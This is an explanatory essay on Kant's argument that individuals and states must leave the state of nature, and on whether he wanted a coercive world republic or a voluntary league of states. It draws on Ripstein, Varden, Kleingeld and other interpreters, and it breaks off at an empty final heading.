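# Kant's duty to leave the international state of nature, and whether it requires a world authority

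## What is a state of nature, and why must people leave it?

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that independent states live with one another in a state of nature and have a duty to leave it. A state of nature is a condition in which parties who affect one another have no common authority to make law, judge disputes and enforce judgments. The phrase belongs to the social contract tradition, whose writers imagined life without government to work out what government is for. Kant's readers still disagree about whether he wanted states to build a federal body with power over its members or a league that any member could quit.

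His claim about states leans on an argument about individual people, which he set out most fully in 1797 in the *Doctrine of Right*, the first half of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. (Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Academy edition, the standard German text, so 6:312 means volume 6, page 312.)

A state of nature, in Kant's sense, is a condition in which people lack public law. It is not a period of history, and it can be perfectly peaceful. In *The Science of Right*, as an older English translation titles the book, Kant contrasts it with civil society, not with society as such, so people in it may have families, customs and friendly neighbours. When people have public law and settle disputes by judgment instead of force, they live in a rightful condition.

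### Right and coercion

The German word *Recht*, usually translated "right", covers law, justice and individual rights. *The Moral Foundation of Right* (Guyer 2024) describes it as the part of morality that people may enforce by coercion. Kant bases it on a single right that everyone has from birth (6:237), the right to freedom, meaning independence from constraint by another person's choice, so far as that independence can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. To be free in this sense is to have no master. A kidnapper therefore takes away your freedom even if he feeds you well, while a rival who outbids you for a house disappoints you but leaves you as free as you were.

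Right concerns only outward conduct. A debtor who pays just because he fears the bailiff has done everything that right requires. Others may enforce a duty of right like this one, but not a duty of virtue, such as gratitude, because that depends on a person's own ends and motives.

Kant argues that coercion is consistent with everyone's freedom, so defined, when it stops a wrong. A wrong is an act that hinders someone's freedom under universal law, so coercion that stops it removes a hindrance to freedom. For Kant, then, to have a right just is to have a title to compel. A creditor with a right to his money, for example, may compel the debtor to pay and need not rely on the debtor's conscience.

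*Kant on Property Rights and the State* explains that if only freedom can justify restricting freedom, as Kant holds, then people cannot be forced to live under a government merely because they would be better off. Kant therefore has to show that someone who stays outside government hinders other people's freedom.

### The disputed field

Suppose Anna fences and ploughs a piece of unowned land, then goes away for a month, and her neighbour Ben lets his goats in. Because Anna is away, Ben wrongs her only if the field is still hers in her absence. If he had pushed her off the land while she stood on it, he would have wronged her person, which we could explain without a theory of property.

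Kant, who also uses the example of a distant field, thinks this kind of ownership must be possible, because a rule that put usable things forever beyond anyone's rightful use would restrict freedom without protecting anyone's. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) finds in Kant three separate reasons why Anna cannot establish her ownership by herself.

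First, Anna's will is not a law for Ben. Before the fence went up, he was free to graze his goats there. If her claim holds, he and everyone else on earth now have a duty they never had before, because Anna decided it. The philosopher A. John Simmons objected that people often impose duties on one another harmlessly, for example by occupying a public tennis court, registering a patent, or buying a rare stamp that other collectors were saving for. Ripstein answers that public tennis courts and patents already presuppose a public authority, and that the stamp's buyer creates no new duty, since the other collectors already had to leave the stamp alone. Taking unowned land does create a new duty, and Anna can bind Ben to it only by using a power that everyone, including Ben, has conferred under a general rule. Kant calls the will behind such a rule "omnilateral", and it is a legislature's job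 to express it. A private agreement between the neighbours would not be enough, because either could abandon it when his or her plans changed.

Even if everyone agrees that the field is Anna's, she has no assurance that others will respect her rights, and neither does Ben. Kant says that nobody has to leave other people's things alone unless everyone else guarantees him the same restraint (6:256). If Ben keeps his goats out while Anna remains free to strip his orchard, his restraint serves her purposes, and she has no standing to demand that of him. Only a common will with power behind it can give both of them the guarantee. Ripstein thinks the guarantee works mainly through remedies and secondarily through deterrence. When the goats eat Anna's barley, a public authority makes Ben replace it, so her right survives the wrong.

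Suppose, finally, that the neighbours have a rule that the boundary runs by the old tree, and someone to enforce it. They can still disagree about which side of the tree it runs on. Varden (2011), in *Coercion and the State*, imagines neighbours who had each always assumed that such a tree stood on their own land, or who had never thought about it until today. A more precise rule helps until the river moves or somebody plants a hedge, and the neighbours again have to apply a general principle to a particular case. A second rule for applying the first would itself need applying, and so on without end. Neither neighbour has to accept the other's reading, so they need a judge with authority to decide for both, whose ruling stands even if it is wrong.

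Solving one of these problems leaves the others in place. If a court has no means of enforcement, Anna is expected to obey a verdict that Ben may ignore. Without a legislature, enforcers simply impose their own opinions by force. Kant therefore wants a legislature, an executive and a judiciary together.

None of the three depends on people being bad. Kant says at 6:312 that the duty to leave the state of nature would hold "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be" (in the translation that Ripstein uses). Each person there has a right to do what seems right and good to him, without depending on anyone else's opinion. Anna and Ben may be honest, patient and fond of each other, and they may well agree about the tree. But if they don't, whichever of them gives way submits to the other's private judgment. Kant therefore says that the state of nature, though not necessarily a condition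 of injustice, is one without justice, because it has no judge competent to decide disputes.

This problem affects even a person's right over his own body to some degree. Ripstein points out that two people can each believe in good faith that the other struck first, and each may defend himself on that belief. Without a court, the question of who was the aggressor has no answer that both must accept.

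### Provisional right, and why people may force one another into a state

Even before there is public law, Anna's fence gives her what Kant calls a provisional right, which is valid for the time being but not finally settled or secured. She holds it in anticipation of a common law that could confirm it and make it conclusive. How much force she may use in the meantime is less clear. Ripstein argues that she may resist only when taking the thing from her means interfering with her body. Kant seems to permit more in §9 of the *Doctrine of Right*, where the holder may resist anyone who disturbs his possession and will not join him under a common law.

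Kant explicitly concludes that if it must be possible to own things, and if ownership can be secure only under public law, then a person may compel everyone with whom he could have a dispute over ownership to enter a civil constitution with him. If Ben refused, neither he nor Anna could have anything as a matter of settled right. Compelling him therefore removes an obstacle to freedom, including his own, which is how Kant reconciles forcing people into a state with their freedom.

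The permission has limits. Anna may make Ben submit with her to a common law. She may not make him submit to her view of the boundary, which would only be one more private will. Nor does the permission reach people who can keep out of each other's way. On an infinite plain, Kant remarks in §13, human beings could have scattered and never met, but they live on a globe. Those who stay in the state of nature and fight it out do each other no wrong, he says, since none of them has an enforceable claim against the rest. They all do "wrong in the highest degree" by choosing to remain there. (Whether one state may force another in the same way is a harder question.)

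### Hobbes and Locke

Kant took the vocabulary of a state of nature from earlier writers, who gave different reasons for leaving it. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people leave it out of fear. With no power over them all, they cannot safely trust one another, and whoever keeps his side of a bargain first risks that the other party won't keep his.

John Locke, writing later in the same century, thought the state of nature inconvenient. According to Varden, he meant that people know too little about what justice requires and judge their own cases with bias, and that the strong can ignore the weak. Locke thought justice was still possible in these conditions, though very hard to achieve. Each person therefore keeps a natural right to interpret and enforce his own rights. Someone who prefers to stay is perhaps foolish but wrongs no one, and only his actual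 consent can bring him under a government.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* identifies the main difference as that Hobbes and Locke appeal to what each person gains by leaving the state of nature, while Kant appeals to the freedom of all. Hobbes's fear would fade among trustworthy people, and most of Locke's inconveniences would fade among impartial and well-informed people, but Kant's three reasons would still apply in full. On Kant's account, refusing to leave is a wrong, and others need not wait for the consent of those who refuse.

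### A matter of principle, or of security?

B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka read Kant differently. In their 2010 commentary on the *Doctrine of Right*, they hold that people already have full rights in the state of nature and lack only security for them. They think the authority to force others into a state comes from a "presumption of badness." On this presumption, it is prudent to assume that others may harm us until they give security to the contrary by submitting to coercive law. In *The Mirage of Kantian Human Rights*, Hanisch (2018) quotes Byrd's view that the state's sole purpose is to secure rights people already have. He contrasts it with the opposite extreme, Alan Brudner's view that before public law there is no property right for a state to protect.

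Varden, who sides with Ripstein, makes two objections to the security reading. Her philosophical objection borrows from Locke. If Ben threatens Anna, she may defend herself, even pre-emptively, but this does not entitle her to make him join a state. Ben might sincerely prefer a life in which both of them keep the right to strike first. If justice were available without a state, it is hard to see what would entitle Anna to overrule him. Her textual objection rests on 6:312, where Kant denies that any experience of human malice makes public coercion necessary, and on 6:267, where he traces the law that divides up the land to a will in the civil condition.

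Some of Kant's texts do support Byrd and Hruschka. At 6:307 he quotes a Latin maxim that everyone counts as bad until he has given security. Ripstein takes this to mean only that nobody has to stake his rights on a guess about his neighbour's character. In an earlier lecture course, preserved in a student's notes, Kant says that people who shared the same insight into right and the same good will would not need a civil state (27:1381). This is harder for Ripstein to explain. He concedes the conflict but holds that the notes do not give Kant's considered view, which seems fair, since Kant himself published the contrary claim. The best evidence for Byrd and Hruschka may be §9, where Kant writes that a civil constitution merely secures to each person what is his and does not assign it to him, though at 6:312 he says that law determines what belongs to each.

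The two passages are perhaps consistent if public law sets the exact limits of claims that people already hold provisionally. The security reading therefore has a real case about how much the state adds to property. It is much weaker on why people must leave the state of nature, because Kant answers that question at 6:312 without any premise about bad character. If the duty rested on the danger that people pose, a long enough record of decent behaviour could release them from it, but on the reading that Ripstein and Varden share, they must leave however well they have behaved.

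### Kant's four texts

Kant wrote about leaving the state of nature, among people and among states, over thirteen years:

- 1784: *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim*, an essay in which conflict drives people, and eventually states, towards law.
- 1793: Kant's *Theory and Practice*, an essay against the saying that what is true in theory may not apply in practice. Its second part gives a short account of the basis of the state.
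- 1795: Kant's *On Perpetual Peace*, his best-known work on relations between states.
- 1797: the *Doctrine of Right*, which has the full argument about individuals and returns to states near the end.

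## Why must states leave their state of nature too?

Suppose a river marks the border between two kingdoms, Northland and Southland, and a flood shifts it, so that a village once on the northern bank is now on the southern one. Under an old treaty, the border follows the river. Northland's ministers take this to mean the river as it ran when the kings signed, and Southland's take it to mean the river wherever it runs now or later. Both sides may be sincere. Each kingdom has courts, but no court has authority over both. Apart from having armies, the kingdoms are therefore in the same position as Anna and Ben with their boundary tree.

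Kant held that states in this position have a duty to leave it, just as individuals do. He argued for this in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, as the Yale translation titles his essay of 1795 (8:354–357), and again in §§53–61 of the *Doctrine of Right*. He never set the argument out in steps, but the two texts together give something like this:

1. States that affect one another and have no common authority are in a state of nature (§§53–54).
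2. In a state of nature each state judges its own case, and if it cannot get agreement it can pursue its right only by force (§56; 8:355).
3. Where force has the last word there is a condition of war, whether or not anyone is fighting (§54; 8:348–349).
4. In that condition a state holds its territory and its other external rights only provisionally (§61).
5. Parties who cannot avoid affecting one another do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to remain in such a condition (§54; 6:307–308).
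6. Neighbouring states cannot avoid affecting one another.
7. Neighbouring states must therefore leave their state of nature and enter a legal condition together (§§54, 61).

Step 2 holds even if the two kings negotiate or ask a third king to arbitrate, because either can walk out of the talks or ignore the arbitrator. What each will accept also depends partly on what he thinks he could win by fighting. If talks fail, a state has no external tribunal to hear its case, as Kant says at 8:355, and only war is left.

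Step 5 also needs care, because Kant says in a single sentence of §54 that states in this condition do no wrong to anyone and that the condition itself is wrong in the highest degree. Suppose Southland's troops occupy the village. Northland can hardly complain that Southland acted on its own judgment, because Northland claims the same freedom for itself. But both kingdoms do wrong by remaining in a condition where the stronger army settles such questions.

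One sentence at 8:355 seems to contradict this conclusion. Kant writes there that the natural law requiring individuals to leave their lawless condition "cannot also apply to states under international right", because states already have a legal constitution inside their borders and have outgrown the coercion of others. In the next sentence, however, he says that reason condemns war as a way of pursuing one's rights and makes peace an immediate duty. His reason for treating states differently is a reason to deny that one state may force another under a common law, but not to deny the duty itself. Two years later, he asserted that duty without qualification at the start of §61, where he claims that nations, like individual men, have a duty to leave their natural state.

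### Peace and truce

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant argues that peace requires more than the absence of fighting. It "must be established" (8:349), because neighbours who merely refrain from hostilities have not guaranteed that they will continue to do so. In a footnote he adds that a person or people living next to me under no common law harms me just by being there, since their lawlessness is a constant threat. I may require such a neighbour either to enter a common legal condition with me or to go away. Since states cannot move away, only the first option is possible for them.

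Kant's "war" is best understood as a condition in which force would decide if the parties disagreed and neither gave way. Two kingdoms that have been friendly for a century can be in that condition without noticing it until a dispute arises, for instance because a river on their border has moved. Kant also describes the condition in terms of threats, and his passages on states suit Byrd and Hruschka's security reading better than most of what he says about individuals. At 8:354 he even says that each people may demand a common constitution of the others for the sake of its own security. But a long friendship might well remove the threat, and if the duty to leave this condition rested only on danger, it would lapse between states that had good reason to trust each other. In §54 Kant attaches the duty to the condition itself, whatever anyone's intentions.

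A peace treaty doesn't by itself take states out of the state of nature. Kant's first preliminary article (the essay opens with six such rules, which prepare for peace) rejects any treaty in which a party secretly keeps back a claim for a later war. He has in mind two governments that sign because they are too exhausted to go on fighting, each intending to start again at the first good opportunity. Such a treaty is only a truce. Mary Campbell Smith, who translated the essay in 1903, thought that Greek treaties at the time of the Persian War were openly of this kind and gave each side time to recover its strength. A real peace cancels all the existing causes of war, including claims that nobody has yet found in the archives. Kant therefore thinks that adding the word "perpetual" to "peace" is redundant and somewhat suspicious.

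Even an honest treaty ends only the current war. The condition of war continues, since either side can find a new pretext and still judges its own case. Winning does not settle who was right either. If Northland beats Southland and keeps the village, it has shown only that it has the better army. Kant therefore says in §58 that the victor may not charge the loser for the cost of the war. To do so, the victor would have to declare the loser's war unjust, and no court has ruled that it was.

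### The balance of power and standing armies

European statesmen of Kant's time had a different answer to the danger of war, the balance of power. Under this system, states shift their alliances so that none becomes strong enough to overpower the rest, and each keeps the peace because it expects to lose a war. In *Theory and Practice* (8:312), Kant dismisses the idea that this could bring lasting peace. He compares it to a house in Jonathan Swift that an architect built so perfectly by the laws of equilibrium that it fell down as soon as a sparrow landed on it. In the same essay, Kant says that the only remedy is international right with enforceable public laws to which every state submits (quoted in Laschet, *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant*).

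The joke about the sparrow is about stability. A good harvest, a royal marriage or a new kind of gun can upset a balance of power, and then somebody has to restore it, perhaps by fighting. But Kant's main complaint would apply even to a perfectly stable balance, because Northland and Southland would each hold back only as long as it judged that doing so served its interests, and nobody would have decided whose village it was.

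In his third preliminary article, Kant describes how such calculations drive states to arm. A standing army is always ready to fight, so it threatens the neighbours whatever its owner intends. The neighbours raise more men, and the first state then raises more again, in a competition that has no natural limit. Eventually the expense of maintaining these armies makes peace more expensive than a short war. A government may then attack to be rid of the burden, so the army it raised for safety becomes a cause of aggression.

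None of this requires anyone to be greedy or malicious, although Kant thought many rulers were both. He also objects to standing armies because a state that hires men to kill and be killed uses them as machines. He has no such objection to citizens who voluntarily train from time to time to defend their country.

Kant thinks a hoard of treasure could have the same effect as an army. Other states would feel compelled to attack a rich neighbour first if it were not so hard to find out how rich it was. He counts military power, alliances and money as the three kinds of power states use against each other, and suspects that money may be the most reliable tool of war. His fourth article forbids states to borrow for their foreign quarrels, because a government with good credit can raise a war chest larger than the wealth of all the others combined. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of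 Modern Idealism* concludes that for Kant any gain in relative power, whether military, financial or diplomatic, provokes a state's neighbours.

Kant wants states to abolish standing armies "gradually". He counts this article among those that a government may carry out late if circumstances require, as long as the government doesn't lose sight of the aim.

### What states may do in the meantime

Until they have a common law, states keep a right to go to war, which is their only means of pursuing a claim that others reject. Kant limits this right by requiring a government to first have its citizens' consent, through their representatives, both to war in general and to each declaration of it (§55). He rejects an argument that a lawyer might offer a king, and that he thinks monarchs may vaguely have in mind. It holds that the state may use up cattle and potatoes because they are plentiful only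 when it protects those who raise them, and that it may use up its population for the same reason. Kant grants that this may be true of potatoes, but he says that citizens have a share in making the law and no one may treat them as a crop.

A state may go to war over an actual injury. In §56 Kant counts a reprisal as an injury if the state carrying it out has not first tried to get satisfaction peacefully. He also wants states to declare war before they start it, since a declaration that the other side accepts is something like a contract to settle the matter by fighting.

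In §57 Kant admits that it is hard even to conceive of a law that applies once fighting begins. His solution is that states must fight in ways that still allow them to leave the state of nature afterwards. He therefore rules out wars of extermination and of subjugation, which would destroy one of the parties that ought to enter a legal condition. He also forbids states to use assassins, poisoners and spies, or to spread false news, and would probably forbid snipers too, because people who had used such methods could not trust each other to make peace. An occupying army may raise contributions from the inhabitants, but it must give receipts, because its enemy is their state and it has no right to rob them.

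Kant also forbids wars of punishment, because he holds that only a superior can punish and states have no superior. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'*, points out that this view is far from the older just war tradition. Augustine and Aquinas thought a just war had to have a punitive purpose, and even Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, thought it could have one.

The lack of a superior makes another of Kant's ideas puzzling. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he says that nobody can declare either side in a war an unjust enemy, since that would take a judge's verdict (8:346–347). Yet §60 of the *Doctrine of Right* gives states rights against an unjust enemy. Kant defines an unjust enemy as a state whose publicly expressed will, in word or deed, reveals a maxim (a principle of action) that would make peace among nations impossible if everyone followed it. His example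 is a state that breaks public treaties. Such a state threatens the freedom of all the others, and they may unite to take away its power to do so. They may use as much force as they need, but only of permissible kinds. (The old Hastie translation reverses this.) They may not divide up its territory, as Prussia, Russia and Austria had done to Poland by 1795, but they may have its people adopt a constitution less inclined to war.

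The two passages can be reconciled. Nobody can declare Southland unjust for its view of the river, because the treaty allows that reading and no judge has ruled on it. But if Southland announced that it would keep no treaty that had become inconvenient, Northland could see without a ruling on the river that peace was impossible on those terms. The idea of an unjust enemy is still open to abuse, because each state decides for itself whether another has broken a treaty, and a government that wants a war will usually decide that its enemy has. Kant also calls the phrase "an unjust enemy in the state of nature" a pleonasm, because the state of nature is already a condition of injustice.

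### May a state attack a neighbour for growing?

In §56 Kant also lists two ways in which one state can threaten another before it has attacked anyone. It can prepare for war, which gives the other a "right of prevention". Or it can merely become formidable by acquiring territory. A powerful neighbour, he says, may injure a weaker state simply by its condition, prior to any action, and in the state of nature an attack on it would be warrantable. He derives the right to maintain a balance of power from this. (Writers today usually call an attack pre-emptive if it forestalls an imminent one and preventive if it forestalls a danger that may come later. An attack on a state because it is growing is preventive.)

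Shell argues that Kant was less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than people tend to think. She quotes a passage about individuals (6:307) where he says that nobody has to wait for actual hostility before coercing someone who already threatens him by his nature.

But two years before he published §56, Kant had given the opposite answer to almost the same question. At 8:384 he asks whether weaker states may join in attacking a neighbour that has grown formidable but has done them no harm. He applies a test of publicity, under which a policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only while it stayed secret. If the weaker states announce that they will attack any neighbour that grows too strong, the strong neighbour will strike first or set them against each other, so their announcement will bring about what they feared. Kant concludes that the policy is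 unjust.

Perhaps Kant was thinking of different conditions. At 8:383 he says that it makes sense to speak of international right only where states already have some sort of legal relation, even if it is just a free association for keeping the peace. The publicity test might then apply to states within such an association, while §56 is explicitly about the state of nature. But his reason at 8:384, that the strong neighbour would strike first, applies whether or not the states belong to an association.

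Reading §56 together with what Kant says about wrong in §54 is more promising. In a state of nature, a state that is attacked has no complaint against the attacker, because it claims the same liberty for itself. On this reading, "warrantable" means only that the attack wrongs nobody in particular, and the attackers still do wrong by keeping everyone in a condition where such attacks make sense. This removes most of the conflict, but probably not all of it. A state that openly adopted a policy of attacking any neighbour that grew would seem to be an unjust enemy by Kant's test in §60, since there could be no peace if every state did the same. Kant doesn't discuss this case. If §56 is right, though, a state can become a legitimate target merely by growing, which gives every state a good reason to want to leave the state of nature.

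### The realist reply

Realists about international relations hold that states act from power and interest, and that talk of duties between them is either empty or a disguise. One version of this view goes back to Hobbes. Laschet notes that Kant took from him the idea that states live in a state of nature. Hobbes held that without a common power there is no law, and without law there is no injustice. On this view, states can't owe each other anything because they have no common power over them.

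Kant grants much of this. He calls Grotius and other writers on international law "tiresome comforters", whose codes have no legal force because nobody can enforce them (8:355). But the duty to leave the state of nature can't presuppose a common power, because it is a duty to set one up. If it did, individuals could never have had a duty to form a state either. Hobbes could perhaps accept that, since he relied on fear to bring people together. A realist who thinks individuals do have this duty needs another reason to excuse states.

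Kant doesn't ask a government to betray its own people by disarming while its neighbours arm, which answers the obvious objection that the duty is too dangerous. At 6:307 he says that nobody has to refrain from taking what others possess unless they give him the same assurance, and §54 is about states leaving the state of nature together. Three of his preliminary articles do bind every government immediately, whatever the others do: it may not sign a peace with secret reservations, interfere by force in another state's constitution, or fight by methods that destroy all future trust. So a realist would be wrong to conclude that a duty no state can fulfil alone will never require anything of anyone. But these demands are modest compared with leaving the state of nature, and the realist is right that a state can't fulfil that larger duty until others join it.

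Kant concedes that no state has ever given up a war because someone cited Grotius. Yet governments keep citing Grotius, even to justify attacks, and Kant takes this homage to the concept of right as a sign of a moral disposition that is dormant for now. Shell identifies this as one of two claims on which the essay's hopeful conclusion rests. The other is that people can consistently put the idea of right into practice. The homage is rather thin evidence of a moral disposition, since people can also claim to be in the right insincerely. But Kant needs it only to support his hope that states will do their duty, not his argument that they have one. A ruler can escape the charge of inconsistency by saying, like the Gallic prince whom Kant quotes, that nature gives the strong the right to be obeyed, but he then has no grounds for complaint if someone stronger demands his obedience.

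### Are states too strong to need a common law?

A different reply accepts that states can have duties but denies that they need what individuals need. Hobbes observed that even the weakest individual can kill the strongest, whereas a large state has much less to fear from a small one. He also thought that rulers are permanently armed against each other, but that their subjects can still farm and trade behind their forts, so the state of nature is far less miserable for states than for individuals.

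If the duty rested only on danger, this would be a serious objection, at least for large, well-defended states before the invention of nuclear weapons. But it doesn't affect the duty's other ground, because even if Northland's fortresses keep Southland out, they don't make Northland's reading of the treaty binding on Southland.

The comparison also leaves out the people inside the state. Kant tells of a Bulgarian prince whose enemy, the Greek emperor, offered to settle their quarrel by a duel. The prince replied that a smith who has tongs won't pick the red-hot iron out of the embers with his hands. Kant thought rulers are safe in war because they use their subjects as the smith uses his tongs. A king who declares war gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties (8:351), while his subjects fight, pay for the war and repair the damage.

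They also lose something in peacetime. Suppose a farmer in the disputed village holds his land under Northland's law. His title is conclusive against his neighbours, and a Northland court will enforce it. Against Southland, it is only as good as Northland's claim to the village, which is provisional. Laschet argues more generally that rivalry between states makes their citizens' rights provisional too, and quotes Kant's claim in *Idea for a Universal History* that no people can have a perfect civil constitution until states have lawful relations with one another.

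This matters because the argument from individuals to states, often called the domestic analogy, is open to doubt. Laschet objects that a state is an artificial product of history, and that its sovereignty has little in common with a person's moral autonomy. He is criticising Kant's claim that states must keep their independence, but the same doubt would weaken any duty that rested on states being like people. If the duty to leave the state of nature rests instead on what the farmer and the people across the river owe one another, it survives even if a state is only an organisation. Kant allows for this in §53, where he says that the law of nations also covers the relations of individuals in one state with those in another.

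States are better placed than individuals in one respect, because they already have public law within their borders. Individuals who leave the state of nature have no such law to lose, but a bad union with Southland could destroy Northland's courts and constitution. Northland therefore has to find a way out that keeps them.

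## Does Kant ask for a world republic or for a league?

Suppose Northland and Southland agree to leave their state of nature. They could form a state of states (Kant's *Völkerstaat*), a federal body over both kingdoms with a court to decide who owns the village and enough force to make the loser hand it over. Kant calls such a body a world republic when he imagines it covering the earth. Or they could form a league (usually Kant's *Völkerbund*), a permanent pact to bring such disputes to a meeting of ambassadors, with each king free to withdraw whenever he likes. Kant speaks in favor of both on the same page of *Toward Perpetual Peace*.

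### What Kant proposed between 1784 and 1797

Kant's earliest proposal was the most demanding. In *Idea for a Universal History* he wanted states to enter a federation in which even the smallest would rely for its security on a "united power", as Kleingeld (2006) translates it in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, and on rulings under laws that the members had willed together, rather than on its own strength or legal judgment (8:24). Kant had a model in the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer who wanted the Christian rulers of Europe to form a federation with a permanent senate, a court of arbitration and a common army. Like Saint-Pierre, he expected rulers to see that a federation was in their own interest.

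In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant was more hesitant. He predicted that constant wars would finally bring states, "even against their will, to enter into a cosmopolitan constitution" (8:310). But he added that such a universal peace might be more dangerous to freedom than war, because states that grew too large had more than once ended in terrible despotism. In that case, he said, states should form a federation under an agreed law of nations, with no common head (8:311). A page later he again called for public laws backed by power. He imagined a critic objecting that states would never submit to such laws, and that the scheme worked only in the books of Saint-Pierre and Rousseau. Kant replied that he trusted the theory, and that rulers should assume a universal state of states is possible and act to bring it about (8:313).

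By 1795 Kant was recommending something weaker, the "pacific federation" of *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Unlike a peace treaty, which aims to end one war, the federation aims to end all wars (8:356). It acquires no power of its own, and its members do not submit to public laws or to coercion under them. Kant hoped that a powerful and enlightened people would form a republic, that other states would join it in a federation, and that the federation would spread.

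Both ideas appear again in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). In §54, Kant says that the league must have no sovereign power and that its members may renounce it at any time, so they will need to renew it now and then. In §61, he says that the rights of nations can become conclusive only in a universal union of states, which he compares to the union by which a people becomes a state. Yet he goes on to recommend a permanent congress, which neighbouring states may join if they wish and which the members may dissolve whenever they like. His example of such a congress is the assembly at The Hague earlier in the century, where the ministers of royal courts and small republics brought their complaints against one another. He contrasts the congress with the American union, whose members cannot dissolve it because it rests on a constitution.

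Kant's terms are ambiguous. Kleingeld points out that he used the word *Bund* both for a federation with coercive powers and for a loose association without them, so "federation" in an English translation can mean either. The "free states" in the title of the second definitive article (the three definitive articles contain Kant's positive conditions for peace) could be states under no common law, or states that are free as citizens of a republic are free. Readers therefore have to check in each passage what powers Kant gives the body he describes.

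Kant's reasons for moving away from his 1784 view are uncertain. Kleingeld suggests that he may have been watching France, whose new republic announced in the early 1790s that it would liberate other peoples from their tyrants, though most of those peoples did not feel liberated. This would explain why he became reluctant to see states forced into a union, even by a republic. But it can't be the full explanation, because the Dutch at first welcomed the French in early 1795, and Kant was still hopeful enough about France that year to cast it as the centre of his league.

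### Four passages of *Toward Perpetual Peace*

Most of the debate about what Kant wanted concerns four short passages. He argues against something different in each, and at 8:357 he isn't arguing against world government at all, though readers often quote the four together as if he rejected it in all of them.

At 8:354, Kant says that peoples may demand of one another a constitution like a civil one. The result would be a federation of peoples, "not, however, necessarily" a state of peoples. He continues, "Herein would lie a contradiction", because a state consists of a superior who makes laws and a people who obey them, and many peoples under one superior would be only one people. Many commentators take him to mean that the idea of a state of states is self-contradictory. H. B. Nisbet's widely used translation encourages this reading, because in it Kant calls the idea of an international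 state contradictory.

Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that the contradiction is between a world state and international right. International right is law between several states. If there were only one state, all its law would be internal, and international right would have nothing to govern. Kleingeld adds that if Kant had thought a world state impossible, he would hardly have gone on to say that states don't want it. It would also be odd to say that a federation need not be a world state if a world state were impossible. So at 8:354 Kant rejects a state of states as the basis of law between states.

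Critics have replied that states could submit their dealings with one another to a common law and keep control of their internal affairs, so there would still be many states. Caranti, in *The Kantian Federation*, thinks Kant was right not to adopt this solution, because a state that gives up the final say over using force abroad is no longer sovereign. This seems true of external sovereignty, a state's independence of any higher authority in its dealings with other states. But it counts against a state of states only if states are entitled to keep that independence, and at 8:357 Kant says reason requires them to give it up.

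Kant's claim that states have "outgrown" the coercion of others (8:355–356) rules out only a state of states that some states force on others. In his drafts for the essay, he says explicitly that a state may resist being forced into a federation (23:168). The two kingdoms could still agree to set up a common court with a common army. Yet the league Kant describes has no power of enforcement even over members who joined willingly, and he gives no separate reason for this, so his interpreters have had to supply one.

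The most disputed passage is 8:357. According to reason, Kant writes, states have only one way out of their lawless condition. Like individuals, they must give up their wild freedom, get used to binding public laws and form a state of peoples, which would keep growing until it included everyone on earth. But states do not want this, "according to their conception of international right", and so they reject in practice what is right in theory. Kant concludes that, in place of "the positive idea of a world republic", only "the negative surrogate" of a lasting and expanding league can hold back war. The league is a surrogate because it stands in for what reason demands, and negative because it only prevents war, which may still break out again at any time. In Kleingeld's translation, Kant adds in a parenthesis that the league has to serve "if not everything is to be lost", but this parenthesis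 is missing from the Yale version.

In this passage it is states, not Kant, that reject the world republic, and he thinks they are wrong to. In a footnote, he proposes that a nation follow its victory celebrations with a day of repentance, to ask heaven's forgiveness for a great sin of the human race. The sin is that peoples refuse to live under a legal constitution with one another and, proud of their independence, prefer the barbarous means of war. Kleingeld also points out that Kant says only that states do not want a world republic, never that they won't come to want one. In his drafts, Kant says they are unwilling because they mistake international right for a right to remain in the state of nature (23:169).

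At 8:367, Kant argues that even the existing condition of war between separate states is better than a universal monarchy, in which one power outgrows the rest and absorbs them. As a government extends its borders, he says, its laws lose their force, and a "soulless despotism" destroys the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. He thinks every state, or at least every ruler, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world, but nature prevents this by dividing people by language and religion. These differences at first give people reasons to hate one another. As people become more cultivated, however, Kant expects them to agree more on principles and to reach a peace that rests on lively competition between them, unlike peace under a despot, which belongs to a "graveyard of freedom".

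The American philosopher John Rawls cited Kant as his authority for rejecting world government of any kind. Kleingeld objects that Kant is attacking an empire that absorbs its neighbours, not a federation whose members keep their own governments. She is right about what the passage attacks, but one of Kant's reasons also applies to a large federation. If laws weaken with distance, they weaken there too, even if its members joined freely.

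### The argument from size

Two years later, Kant drew that conclusion himself. In §61 of the *Doctrine of Right* he argues that a state of states spread over too large an area could no longer govern it or protect each of its members. Dividing it into several such bodies would bring back a condition of war, because they would face one another as separate states do now. Perpetual peace is therefore, he writes, "an unachievable idea" (6:350).

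If the federal government sat in Vienna in Kant's day and two of its members disputed a valley in the Andes, a complaint would take months to arrive by mule and ship, and the ruling would take months to go back. In the meantime the weaker member would have to defend itself, so it would keep an army and judge for itself when to use it. The federation would formally have laws, but its distant members would still be more or less in a state of nature.

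Kant holds that states have a duty to approach perpetual peace, even if they can never achieve it. This is consistent with his view that no one is obliged to do more than is possible (8:370), because states can always form alliances that bring them closer to peace. Kleingeld thinks that what states must approach is a single state of states. But the sentence in §61 is about alliances that approach perpetual peace, and a league that prevents some wars also does that. A reading of Kant should not rest on this sentence alone.

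How much the argument from size proves depends on facts about communications and government, which have changed. Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019), in *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations?*, treats the argument as a point of politics, which for Kant draws on experience as well as on principles of right. She therefore thinks that an objection valid in the eighteenth century may no longer be valid. The argument is also a weaker case for a league than it seems. It counts against a federation that covers the whole world, but Northland, Southland and a few neighbours could form one small enough to govern. Kant says that several regional federations would be in a condition of war with one another, but he doesn't say that this would be worse than a league, whose members may also go to war with one another.

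### The charge of inconsistency

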